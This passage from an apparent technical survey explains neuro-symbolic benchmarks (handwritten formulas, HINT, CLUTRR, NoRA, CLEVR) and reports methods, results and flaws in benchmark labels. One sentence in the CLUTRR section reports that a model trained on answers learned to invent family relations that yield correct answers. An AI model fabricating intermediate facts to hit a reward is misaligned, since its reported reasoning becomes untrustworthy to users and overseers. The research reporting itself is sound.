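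4. **Replace one symbol.** The method compares the probability of each new symbol with that of the symbol it would replace. Say the network gave the last image 0.5 for 9 and 0.4 for 4, and the fourth image 0.9 for × and 0.05 for +. The ratios are 0.8 for the 4 and about 0.06 for the plus, so the 9 becomes a 4.
5. **Train.** The network trains on 2 + 3 × 4 as if a person had labelled all five images.

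Step 4 can choose a wrong correction. If the network had given the fourth image 0.5 for × and 0.45 for +, the ratio for the plus would be 0.9, and the method would train on 2 + 3 + 9, which also equals 14 but has two wrong symbols. Li and colleagues call this a spurious correction and leave open how to avoid it. Exact inference would divide the training signal among all the readings that give 14, while back-search trains on only one.

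Changing one symbol is not always enough. If the network had also read the 2 as a 7, the formula would be 7 + 3 × 9 = 34, and no single replacement would make it equal 14. The multi-step version therefore sometimes proposes a random change instead, usually to only a few symbols. It always accepts the change if the network gives the new reading a higher probability, and accepts it half the time if the new reading is half as probable. A one-symbol correction to the new reading may then succeed.

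### The original experiment

Li and colleagues compared back-search with REINFORCE and with Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), a related method that stores and reuses successful readings. They also tested REINFORCE and MAPO with a network first trained on a small set of labelled symbols. All five systems used the same small convolutional network, the same parser and 15,000 training steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

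| Training method | Answers, a quarter of the data | Answers, all data | Symbols, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 3.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| MAPO | 5.1 | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| REINFORCE, with labelled start | 53.4 | 68.5 | 96.4 |
| MAPO, with labelled start | 68.7 | 95.6 | 99.1 |
| Back-search | 93.3 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

Back-search did better with a quarter of the data than REINFORCE did with all of it, even when REINFORCE started from labelled examples. Without those examples, REINFORCE learned almost nothing. Its symbol accuracy was 17.0 per cent, while random guessing would get about 16 per cent because the parser already fixes which images are digits and which are operators. Guessing among all 14 symbols would get 7 per cent.

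Some of the other scores are inconsistent. If MAPO misread 3.3 per cent of symbols, at most about 18 per cent of formulas could contain an error, so its answer accuracy should have been at least 81 per cent, but the paper reports 71.7 per cent. REINFORCE with a labelled start has the same problem. The symbol and answer accuracies may come from different points in training, and the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact gaps between them.

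The experiment also makes REINFORCE look weaker than it is. The paper describes a version that draws one reading at a time, and few random readings of a long formula give the right result. In 2024, Solko-Breslin and colleagues used 100 draws per training example, and REINFORCE reached 88.3 per cent without any labelled symbols.

### Two features that make HWF easier

The 1,000 training formulas of length 1 are single digits, so the result of each formula is also the label of its image. These labelled images, about 100 for each digit, make up a tenth of the training examples. They contain less than 2 per cent of the symbols in the training set, but they are enough to start training a digit classifier.

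The network can then learn the operators from formulas of length 3. If it already recognises the 6 and the 3 and the result is 18, the operator must be ×. For 70 of the 100 pairs of digits, the result always identifies the operator. The exceptions include pairs with a 0 or a 1, where two operators often give the same result, and the pairs 2 and 2 (2 + 2 = 2 × 2) and 4 and 2 (4 − 2 = 4 ÷ 2). HWF thus has a natural progression from easy to hard formulas, even if a method sees them in random order. Sum-N has no such progression, because every example has the same number of digits.

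The other helpful feature is that digits and operators alternate. If any of the 14 symbols could appear anywhere, a formula of length 7 would have 14⁷ possible readings, or about 105 million. With digits in the odd positions and operators in the even ones, there are 10⁴ × 4³ = 640,000, about 165 times fewer.

Systems differ in whether they use this. Back-search does, through its parser. Scallop's program for HWF is also a parser, so it derives results only from valid formulas. Dolphin, built by Naik and colleagues, removes all operators from the odd places and all digits from the even places before computing anything. ISED has no such constraint. Solko-Breslin and colleagues declare its input as a list of up to seven symbols, each of which can be any of the 14, and pass the joined symbols to Python's built-in evaluator. That evaluator rejects some invalid readings but would accept the symbols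 2, 3, 4 as the number 234.

ISED still did slightly better than Scallop in those tests, so a method can work without having the alternation built in. But two systems with published HWF-7 scores may have had search spaces of very different sizes.

### Later results on formulas of up to seven symbols

The comparison by Solko-Breslin and colleagues covers seven methods, with ten runs each. The sampling methods could run the program 100 times per training example.

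| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| ISED | 97.3 |
| Scallop | 96.7 |
| IndeCateR | 95.1 |
| REINFORCE | 88.3 |
| A-NeSI | 3.1 |
| NASR | 1.9 |
| DeepProbLog | timed out |

None of them beats the 98.5 per cent that back-search got in 2020. But back-search is more specialised, because it needs a way to work backwards from a result to the missing symbol, which is easy for arithmetic but not for every program.

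The gap between ISED and Scallop is small. With the original mix of formula lengths, their scores correspond to symbol accuracies of about 99.5 and 99.4 per cent. ISED did far worse in other experiments. In a test by Stein and colleagues, it scored 2.3 per cent on formulas of five symbols, while the best general model used with prompting alone scored 25 per cent.

ISED also needed a special setting for HWF. It scores a reading by its least probable symbol and an answer by its highest-scoring reading, instead of multiplying and adding probabilities as usual. If the network reads 1 + 2 as 7 + 2, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, the wrong answer 9 gets a score of 0.3. Training then lowers only the probability of the 7, the least probable symbol.

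A-NeSI does well on short digit sums but scores only 3.1 per cent on handwritten formulas. Its surrogate network only has to learn addition for Sum-N, but for formulas it must also learn precedence and division. Solko-Breslin and colleagues think this program is too complex for the network to imitate. NASR, a variant of REINFORCE, samples only one reading per example. It was also designed to fine-tune a perception model that already works, so training from scratch puts it at a disadvantage.

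### Formulas of up to 19 symbols

Naik and colleagues extended the task to formulas of up to 15 and 19 symbols. Even when digits and operators must alternate, a formula of length 19 has 2.6 × 10¹⁵ possible readings. Dolphin handles this partly by evaluating each multiplication or division as soon as it can. It stores both 2 + 3 × 4 and 2 + 2 × 6 as 2 + 12, so the two readings merge. It does this symbolic work once for a whole batch of examples and runs the probability calculations on the graphics card.

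The table shows training time in hours. IndeCateR+ is a version of IndeCateR for larger inputs.

| Method | HWF-7 | HWF-15 | HWF-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Scallop | 2.8 | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| IndeCateR+ | 3.8 | 7.0 | 17.4 |
| ISED | 4.4 | 16.6 | 25.9 |

Given enough time, IndeCateR+ matched Dolphin's accuracy on HWF-19. Scallop and ISED did not learn the longer versions properly even without a time limit. Scallop's 50.6 hours on HWF-19 can't cover a complete training run, because one pass through the data takes it about 109 hours, according to the same paper.

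Dolphin's accuracy depends heavily on how it tracks probabilities. In one setting, it stores only the total probability of all the readings that lead to each intermediate result. In another, it stores the K most probable readings. On HWF, storing readings raised answer accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points, but on Sum-N, storing the total was better by 72 points. Naik and colleagues explain that a few readings can't represent all the ways to reach a sum. On HWF, they argue, using the total spreads the training signal over too many symbols, while storing readings directs it to the symbols that mattered most.

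Scores also depend on K, the number of stored readings. On HWF-19, Dolphin scored 8.9 per cent with K = 1, 99.2 per cent with K = 3 and 95.8 per cent with K = 7. A poor score on this task may therefore result only from a poor choice of K.

The 99.2 per cent is surprisingly high, since it is better than the original back-search result on much shorter formulas. HWF-19's 32,000 training formulas probably helped. How the researchers split the data may also have contributed. Their HWF-7 has 9,600 training and 2,400 test formulas, the same total as the original 10,000 and 2,000. If they pooled the original formulas and split them again, some test images would also appear in training, which the original design prevented.

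### Training without the short formulas

*On Improving Neurosymbolic Learning by Exploiting the Representation Space* (Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues, February 2026) uses a version of HWF without the short formulas. All training formulas have exactly 7 or 15 symbols, so no example labels a digit directly any more. This version also has three operators instead of four.

Their method, CLIPPER, discards unlikely readings before training. It assumes that two images with similar internal representations in a network show the same symbol. If an image closely resembles another that can only be 0, 1 or 2 in its own example, CLIPPER drops the readings in which the first image is an 8. It solves an optimisation problem to choose which readings to drop, keeping at least one for each example.

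CLIPPER raised Dolphin's symbol accuracy from 22.7 to 33.2 per cent on formulas of length 7, and from 17.0 to 23.4 per cent on formulas of length 15. All four accuracies are very low. At length 7, random guessing that respects the alternation of digits and operators would get 20 per cent, so Dolphin alone had learned almost nothing.

The experiment doesn't show whether HWF is solvable only because of its short formulas. Naik, Tsamoura and colleagues ran Dolphin with the single-number setting, which the original Dolphin paper had found to be much worse on HWF, and trained on a random sample of the possible readings. A fairer test would remove the short formulas and keep Dolphin's best setting.

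### HINT, a test of longer formulas and unknown rules

HWF tests a learner on formulas of the same lengths as those in training, and the program already contains the rules of arithmetic. Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics*, therefore classify it as a test of perception only. Their successor to HWF, HINT (Handwritten arithmetic with INTegers), does not supply the rules, so a system has to learn from images and results alone what the symbols look like, how they combine and what they mean.

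HINT also uses CROHME images, but adds brackets. All results are non-negative integers because subtraction stops at 0 and division rounds up, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 2 ÷ (5 × 4) is 1. The 998,000 training formulas have up to 10 operators, and no value, including intermediate results, exceeds 100. The 46,620 test formulas have up to 20 operators and values of up to 10,000. They all use new images and fall into five groups, so that longer formulas and larger numbers can be tested separately.

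Li and colleagues tested ordinary neural networks with no built-in program. The best was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, modified to handle long inputs better. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, first with images and then with typed symbols, which need no perception.

| Test formulas | Images | Typed symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Same formulas as in training | 88.4 | 98.0 |
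| New formulas, same range | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Longer formulas | 62.5 | 78.2 |
| Larger numbers | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| Longer formulas and larger numbers | 19.0 | 22.4 |

On formulas like those in training, the network's accuracy is about 10 points lower with handwritten images than with typed symbols. On formulas with larger numbers, the difference is less than one point because the network fails even with typed symbols. It almost never gets an answer above 100 right, and its training data contained none. A neuro-symbolic learner with a calculator would not have this problem, so a high score on HWF is not evidence that a system has learned arithmetic.

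The language model GPT-3, which was not trained on HINT, got 8.6 per cent of typed formulas right when it answered directly and 27.6 per cent when it reasoned step by step. It got 49 per cent right on formulas with larger numbers, far more than the trained networks, but only 5 per cent on longer formulas.

The same group later built a neuro-symbolic system for HINT, described in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). It learns a perception model, a parser and a small program for the meaning of each symbol, starting from basic operations such as adding one or testing equality. Its training extends back-search. When a result is wrong, the system can change a symbol, the formula's structure or an operator's meaning until the result is right, and it then trains all three parts on the correction. It beat the previous best accuracy on HINT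 by 23 per cent.

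## What does kinship reasoning in CLUTRR test?

In CLUTRR, the learner reads a short story about a family and has to work out how two given people are related. The story never states that relation, but it states others that imply it. Each image in the handwritten formula task contains exactly one symbol, whereas here the learner has to find the symbols in the text. A perception model has to work out which people each sentence connects, how they are related and in which direction, since "Tom's father Bill" and "Bill's father Tom" mean different things. A program can then combine these relations to infer the answer.

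Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark in *CLUTRR*, which stands for Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning. They built it to test language models in general, not neuro-symbolic learners. Earlier research had found that language models often did well on reading tests by exploiting statistical quirks in the data. Sinha and colleagues wanted to control how much reasoning each question needs.

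### How the generator builds a story

1. **Create a family.** The generator invents people at random and decides who married whom and who their children are. It then applies a set of kinship rules to add all the other relations, such as grandparents and aunts.
2. **Choose the answer.** It picks one relation between two people as the target.
3. **Find facts that prove it.** It replaces the target with two facts that imply it, then replaces one of those with two more, until it has as many facts as it needs. This technique is called backward chaining. The number of facts is the chain length.
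4. **Write the story.** Crowd workers wrote 6,016 short texts for sets of one, two or three facts. The generator inserts new names into these texts and joins several of them to make longer stories.

The workers could write anything that mentioned every person and every fact without revealing the answer. Other workers reviewed the texts, and the benchmark uses the 79 per cent that passed. The names come from a list of 300 common English names and give no clue to the answer beyond a person's gender.

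The generator has 16 rules, each of which merges two relations into one.

| Result | Pairs that give it |
|---|---|
| Child | child's sibling; spouse's child |
| Parent | sibling's parent; child's grandparent |
| Sibling | parent's child; sibling's sibling; child's uncle or aunt |
| Grandchild | child's child; grandchild's sibling; spouse's grandchild |
| Grandparent | parent's parent; sibling's grandparent |
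| Uncle or aunt | parent's sibling |
| Nephew or niece | sibling's child |
| Son- or daughter-in-law | child's spouse |
| Parent-in-law | spouse's parent |

### Solving one story

One story in the paper has four facts. Celina has been visiting her sister Fran, and Fran is Bethany's daughter. Ronald loves visiting his aunt Bethany. Samuel's son Ronald has entered rehab. The task is to work out how Celina is related to Samuel.

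The chain from Samuel to Celina follows the story in reverse order. Samuel's son is Ronald, Ronald's aunt is Bethany, Bethany's daughter is Fran, and Fran's sister is Celina. Three rules reduce these four relations to one.

1. A child's aunt is a sister, so Bethany is Samuel's sister.
2. A daughter's sister is a daughter, so Celina is Bethany's daughter.
3. A sister's daughter is a niece, so Celina is Samuel's niece.

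The order matters. A program that worked strictly from left to right would find that Fran is Samuel's niece and then get stuck, because there is no rule for a niece's sister. A program therefore has to try different groupings, and sometimes none works. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applied the rules to 4,361 test questions with two to eight facts. In 158 of them, the shortest chain between the two people did not reduce to a single relation, though 149 of those had another chain that did.

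Even if the people in a chain of ten links were already identified, 20 possible relations per link would give 20¹⁰ possible readings, or about ten trillion. The program can avoid listing them by storing which relations are possible for each stretch of the chain and merging neighbouring stretches. With the genders written out there are 62 rules, so a chain of ten links takes at most about 10,000 rule checks. Exact probabilities are harder to compute, because the same reading can often lead to its answer through several groupings of the links, and adding up all the derivations would count it more than once.

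### Testing beyond the training stories

Researchers can use the generator to make test stories differ from training stories in several ways. In the original experiments, Sinha and colleagues held out 20 per cent of the crowd-written texts for testing, so a system had to understand new wordings. They also held out 10 per cent of the combinations of three or more facts. Every pair of facts could still appear in training, so a system could learn all the rules but had to combine them in new ways.

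The best-known test includes longer chains of facts than those used in training. For example, a system trains on stories with two or three facts, then answers questions about stories with two to ten. The CLUTRR paper also reports results for systems trained on two, three and four facts. It used 5,000 training stories and 100 test stories for each length, and repeated every experiment ten times.

A story can also contain facts that the answer doesn't require:

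- **Supporting facts** form a second route between people on the chain. They could help to derive the answer, but nobody needs them.
- **Irrelevant facts** start from one of the two people in the question and lead away from the other. For Samuel and Celina, this could be a sentence about Samuel's mother.
- **Disconnected facts** are about people who have no link to the chain.

### What the first experiments found

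Sinha and colleagues compared a graph attention network, which received the facts directly, with systems that had to read the stories. The network's input was a graph with people as points and relations as labelled links between them. All the systems had to learn the rules from examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on noise-free stories of two and three facts.

| System | No noise | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
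|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network, given the facts | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| BERT with an added LSTM | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| MAC | 63 | 71 | 69 | 59 |
| LSTM with attention | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| BERT | 37 | 28 | 24 | 24 |

BERT is a 2018 language model, which the researchers used without changing its weights. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word. MAC was the leading system on CLEVR at the time.

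The graph network was perfect on clean stories but did badly when supporting facts created loops in the family graph, because its training data contained no loops. When the training and test stories had the same kind of noise, it scored at least 93 per cent for each kind. According to the paper, disconnected facts did not lower its accuracy, but the published scores fell from 100 to 80 per cent with these facts added.

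Some text systems did better with extra facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that they gave clues about people's gender. Knowing a person's gender rules out half the possible answers, so a system can improve without reasoning any better.

Every system became less accurate as chains grew longer than those in training. Adding stories with four facts to the training set helped all the systems, especially the graph network. In another experiment, the researchers used a smaller set of crowd-written texts, with the same texts in training and testing. The text systems then did about as well as the graph network on new combinations of facts, so their main problem had been understanding new wordings.

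People found the task hard too. Untrained crowd workers, who spent 83 seconds per story on average, got 85 per cent right with two facts and 77 per cent with three. Their accuracy fell to 48, 42 and 41 per cent with four, five and six facts. Trained annotators with pen and paper got everything right and took about six minutes per story.

### One name, several tasks

CLUTRR scores from different papers may measure very different abilities, because the input can be a story or a list of facts. Some systems are also given the rules, while others learn them from examples.

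| Input | Rules | What the system still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Given | Find a chain and apply the rules in a workable order |
| Facts | Learned | Learn the rules and apply them to longer chains |
| Story | Given | Read the relations |
| Story | Learned | Read the relations and learn the rules |

The version of CLUTRR with stories and given rules fits the set-up the five benchmarks share. Stein and colleagues use this version to compare Scallop with prompted models.

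When the facts are given as input and the rules must be learned, much of the work is easy. A story with two facts is an example of one rule, because its label is the relation that the two given relations combine to form. These stories help as much as the single digits do in the handwritten formula task. The remaining work is to learn the rules without adding false ones and to apply them many times in a row.

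Prompted models get no training on the task but already know about families from ordinary text, so they don't fit neatly into either category of rules. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, measured how much familiar words help. He gave four models 500 kinship problems in two forms, one using ordinary language and the other using made-up words with definitions, such as "wug" for siblings. The models had to answer without visible reasoning. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, got 96.8 per cent right with ordinary words and 70.2 per cent with made-up ones. Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model, scored 98.4 and 93.0 per cent.

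The difference almost disappeared in the three smaller models when they could reason for up to 512 tokens before answering, so they could use new definitions, but it took extra reasoning. The made-up version also had longer prompts and a different order of facts, so the words alone may not explain the whole difference. Pashby's problems are not from CLUTRR, but the results suggest that a prompted model's CLUTRR score depends partly on kinship knowledge that a trained system has to learn from examples.

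### Prompted models on longer chains

*Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) tested five prompted models on a sample of about 3,000 CLUTRR stories, using each model in three ways. In a single pass, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered. In the extraction method, the model only listed the facts, and a program found a chain and applied the rules. In the repair method, the model wrote out its reasoning and a program corrected it.

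The table shows accuracy in per cent by chain length for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and a small open model.

| Model and method | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single pass | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, extraction | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, repair | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single pass | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extraction | 89 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
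| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repair | 90 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B, single pass | 57 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B, extraction | 75 | 71 | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B, repair | 73 | 73 | 67 | 62 |

In the extraction method, a program applies the rules without mistakes, so nearly all of the method's errors come from the list of facts. GPT-5.4's scores are roughly what a model would get if it read 95 to 97 per cent of the facts correctly and its errors were independent.

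The model is prompted to number its steps and mark each one as stated in the story or inferred from two earlier steps, so that the program can repair them. Suppose the model correctly lists that Bethany is Samuel's sister and Celina is Bethany's daughter, but infers that Celina is Samuel's cousin. The program looks up "sister's daughter", finds "niece" and corrects the step. It then deletes everything after that step, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the program finds no more errors in the steps it can check.

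On the longest chains, repair raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 15 points and Qwen's by 43. For Qwen, it also beat extraction by 15 points on these chains. Chen and Ma explain that errors in extracting facts and building the family graph accumulate on long chains, while repair preserves what the model has already interpreted correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, repair's 5-point advantage over extraction is smaller than the variation between test runs.

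The paper's title refers to Popper, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Popper learned the rules from the models' reasoning on 200 two-fact stories. Chen and Ma then compared these rules with the benchmark's own and added any that were missing. The repair method therefore had the complete rules, so its scores aren't comparable with those of systems that had to learn them.

### How much of the difficulty is in the reading?

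In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested one system on both facts and stories, which makes it possible to separate reading from reasoning. The system keeps a record for every pair of people. In each round, it looks for a third person who connects the pair and uses its rules to work out how the two are related. It learns these rules from the answers to stories with two facts.

The system learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules in all six runs when it received the facts directly. After training on stories with two to four facts, it answered 1,039 of 1,048 test questions correctly, including all 826 with five to ten facts. Other systems had come close on this version, and the best earlier score for ten facts was 98 per cent.

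Mohsenvand had scored four earlier versions of the training procedure on the same test stories, so the final design benefited from the test results. One version accepted all 8,000 possible rules and answered only 6.7 per cent of the stories correctly. Others learned the 62 correct rules plus dozens of false ones, which hurt the results a little on one data split and a lot on another. Learning the rules from two-fact stories is therefore not quite automatic, even with perfect input.

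When the input was a story, Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, first extracted the relations. The table compares several versions of this system with other models on the same test file. Mohsenvand quotes the scores for Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from another paper, *Path-of-Thoughts*.

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone, reasoning step by step | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reads, each relation simply true or false | 34.6 |
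| Qwen2.5-7B reads, each relation with a probability | 56.5 |
| The same, with reading trained from answers | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, no hand-written rules | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o, no hand-written rules | 57.6–61.9 |
| GPT-4o, with rules written by experts | 67.7 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 73.2 |
| Mohsenvand's system, given the facts | 99.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model identified 88.6 per cent of the stated relations correctly, but it assigned a relation to 31 per cent of the pairs for which the story stated none. If the system treats every relation as certain, one invented link can create false connections throughout the family. Keeping the probabilities lets it choose the most probable derivation instead, much as Scallop does when it keeps only the best proof. This change raised accuracy by 22 points without further training.

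Training the reading step on answers added another 8 points, but part of that gain came from the model learning to produce made-up family relations that happen to lead to right answers.

Mohsenvand ranks the paper's system above all others Mohsenvand found for CLUTRR that use no hand-written rules, "except frontier reasoning models". The evidence for that exception is GPT-5's score of 73.2 per cent, and newer models may do much better. In November 2026, Mohsenvand gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, 64 algorithm problems with 64 items each, some of which involved searching graphs. It solved 63 of them exactly, without tools. The model was not tested on CLUTRR, but long chains of exact steps are clearly no longer a general obstacle for the strongest models.

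### Labels that real families leave open

Some CLUTRR answers are correct only under the benchmark's own conventions. In one sample story, Christopher is Charles's son and Randolph's nephew. The labeled answer is that Randolph is Charles's brother. In a real family, Randolph could also be the brother of Christopher's mother, which would make him Charles's brother-in-law.

Four of the 16 rules have this problem. A child's uncle or aunt can be a sibling-in-law, and a child's grandparent can be a parent-in-law. A spouse's child or grandchild can come from an earlier marriage. Jwa and colleagues found at least one such combination in about 47 per cent of their 4,361 questions, which leaves 2,307. Many of these have labels that assume a parent's child is a full sibling, when the child could be a half-sibling. Excluding those leaves only 330 questions whose labels are correct for every real family,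 and all 330 have just two facts. Testing long chains therefore requires accepting the benchmark's conventions.

Even the crowd workers' instructions contained an example of this kind. They stated that Vincent is Tim's son and Martha is Tim's wife, and gave "Martha is Vincent's mother" as the implied fact.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified kinship and gender to keep the task manageable. They also chose the rules to avoid ambiguity, but did not fully succeed. Mohsenvand traces the nine errors on the facts version to stories in which the benchmark's rules give two different relations. Suppose a woman's husband has a son, and the son has a grandmother. Combining the first two relations makes the boy the woman's son, and his grandmother her mother. Starting with the last two makes the grandmother the husband's mother, and therefore the woman's mother-in-law. Both are possible,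 since a child normally has two grandmothers, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

A trained system can learn these conventions from thousands of labels, for example that a child's uncle always counts as the parent's brother, but a prompted model has to guess them. Jwa and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 264 questions with the facts listed rather than told in a story. When it had to choose one of the kinship terms, it got about 92 per cent right. When the prompt also allowed it to reply that the facts were insufficient or contradictory, its accuracy dropped to 44.7 per cent. Adding the benchmark's rules to that prompt raised it to 89.0 per cent. GPT-5 probably declined to answer many questions because the facts wouldn't settle them in real life.

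This also complicates Chen and Ma's results. If a model infers that a son's aunt is a sister-in-law, the repair program can mark this as an error and replace it with "sister". Some of the 15 points that GPT-5.4 gained on long chains may therefore come from adopting the benchmark's conventions, not from better reasoning. Their results don't show how many.

### Problems that one path can't solve

A different criticism is that CLUTRR tests only a narrow kind of reasoning. All its rules merge two neighbouring relations into one. A solver can therefore pick a path between the two people, shorten it step by step and ignore everyone else. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) argues that several successful systems are designed around this strategy, so good scores on CLUTRR don't show that they can do other kinds of relational reasoning.

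In October 2025 they released NoRA, a benchmark that requires more than following a path. One of its stories contains these facts: John is Mary's child, John lives in Rome, and John and Eve are schoolmates. The question is whether Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary through John to Rome doesn't settle this, because John could be an adult who lives apart from her. But under NoRA's rules, schoolmates are underage and underage children live in the same place as their parents, so Mary must live in Rome. Eve is not on any path between Mary and Rome, so a solver that looked only at paths would miss her. In a similar example, a solver can infer that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt only by using facts about Wes, who is not on any path between them.

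NoRA supplies the facts directly, and systems have to learn the rules from examples. Two people can have several relations at once, and an answer is correct only if it contains all of them and no others. Some stories include ambiguous facts, such as that Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul.

The training problems need at most two facts from outside the path. The table shows percentage accuracy on problems without ambiguous facts. The Edge Transformer, which keeps a record for every pair of people, performed best overall. The other two systems are graph neural networks.

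| System | Similar to training | More reasoning steps | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer | 80.0 | 82.2 | 11.0 |
| NBFNet | 67.9 | 76.4 | 4.3 |
| EpiGNN | 53.9 | 71.6 | 4.5 |

The systems could handle more steps but not more off-path facts. Problems with many steps tended to be easier in other ways, though, which inflated the results for them. When Das and colleagues compared problems of otherwise similar difficulty, the Edge Transformer's accuracy fell from over 80 per cent with four steps to between 20 and 60 per cent with six.

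They then made a second version of NoRA in which every test problem consists of pieces that also occur in training problems. The systems still did badly when the number of off-path facts grew. A lack of suitable training examples can't explain these failures, because a system that had learned to combine the pieces could solve every test problem.

Das and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and gave it all the rules. It was nearly perfect when every necessary fact was on the path. Its accuracy dropped sharply with three off-path facts, and it solved none of the problems that also needed seven reasoning steps. On some longer problems it did slightly better because it found shortcuts.

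A neuro-symbolic learner with a fixed program could reason correctly with NoRA's off-path facts if its program were the logic solver that Das and colleagues used to compute the correct answers. But its perception model would have to read more of the story correctly. In CLUTRR, the model can miss a sentence about someone outside the chain and the learner can still get the right answer, while in a written version of NoRA, the answer could depend on a sentence about a schoolmate.

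## What does answering questions about CLEVR scenes test?

Each CLEVR question needs its own program, whereas in digit addition, handwritten formulas and CLUTRR, one program works for every example. The input is a computer-generated picture of a few simple objects together with an English question, such as "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" A system has to interpret the picture and work out from the question which operations to carry out on the objects.

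Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed *CLEVR* to be a test that a system could not pass by exploiting biases in the data. In collections of ordinary photographs, for example, people tend to ask "What covers the ground?" when there is snow, so a system can answer "snow" without looking at the photograph. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, and alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

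### Scenes and questions

Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", in one of eight colours, which gives 96 possible kinds of object. Software picks the properties at random, places the objects so that each is at least partly visible, and renders the scene with small random changes to the camera and the lights. It also records the properties and position of every object.

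CLEVR defines words for position exactly. One object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. "Left", "right" and "in front" are defined the same way.

| Part of the data set | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70,000 | 699,989 |
| Validation | 15,000 | 149,991 |
| Test | 15,000 | 149,988 |

About 854,000 of these million questions are distinct. They come from 90 question families, each of which consists of a program with blanks and an average of four English phrasings with the same blanks. Filling in "red" turns one of them into "How many red things are there?", and the matching program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. There are five broad types of question:

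- **Existence:** Is there a small green cube?
- **Counting:** How many spheres are left of the red cube?
- **Comparing numbers:** Are there more cubes than metal things?
- **Asking for a property:** What material is the large sphere?
- **Comparing properties:** Is the cube the same colour as the cylinder?

The answer is always "yes", "no", a number from 0 to 10 or one of the 15 property values. With only 28 possible answers, a system could do well by guessing, so Johnson and colleagues took several steps to make guessing less effective. The generator rejects a question about "the cube right of the sphere" if several cubes fit the description. It also rejects the question if the scene has only one cube, because a system could then ignore the sphere. It discards questions until the answers within each question family are about equally common.

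To check the result, they trained a network that read the questions but never saw the pictures. When asked for a property, it did no better than chance, scoring about 12.5 per cent for colour and 33 per cent for shape. But it answered 60 per cent of the existence questions and 42 per cent of the counting questions correctly. Longer descriptions fit fewer objects, so the wording still helps the network guess the answer.

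### Running one program

One of the examples in the CLEVR paper has a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube at the front. The question is the one about the colour of the cube behind the cylinder. Its program has seven operations:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | Large cube, cylinder, small cube |
| Keep the cylinders | Cylinder |
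| Check that exactly one object is left | Cylinder |
| Find everything behind it | Large cube |
| Keep the cubes | Large cube |
| Check that exactly one object is left | Large cube |
| Look up its colour | Brown |

Both cubes in this example are brown, so "What color is the cube?" has the same answer, and a system could be right without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues therefore computed the shortest program that gives the right answer for each question and picture. The accuracy of the systems they tested was unrelated to the length of the full program, but it fell as the shortest sufficient program got longer.

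Position words can be misleading in the same way. If a question mentions a purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, a system can often find the right cube by looking for a purple one in the front half of the picture. When the researchers removed the questions about properties that this trick could solve, the best system in the original tests did much worse on the remaining ones.

### Who supplies which part

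A complete CLEVR system has to find the objects, name their properties, translate the question into a program and run the program. The well-known neuro-symbolic systems all use a hand-written part to run the program, but they differ in how they obtain the other parts.

NS-VQA (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018, *Neural-Symbolic VQA*) gets the most help. Its image network trained on 4,000 extra scenes in which every object's outline, properties and position were labelled. A second network translates the question into a program. It trained first on 270 questions with their correct programs, three from each family, and then on questions with only answers, using REINFORCE. The program runs in ordinary Python on the list of objects that the image network produces. Unlike the systems trained on digit sums, NS-VQA therefore doesn't learn its visual symbols from answers.

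*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) comes much closer to answer-only supervision. Its model, NS-CL, learns without property labels or correct programs, but it does use a list of the possible operations and an object detector trained on 4,000 scenes with a box drawn around each object. The detector locates the objects, and NS-CL learns what "red" or "cube" means from questions and answers.

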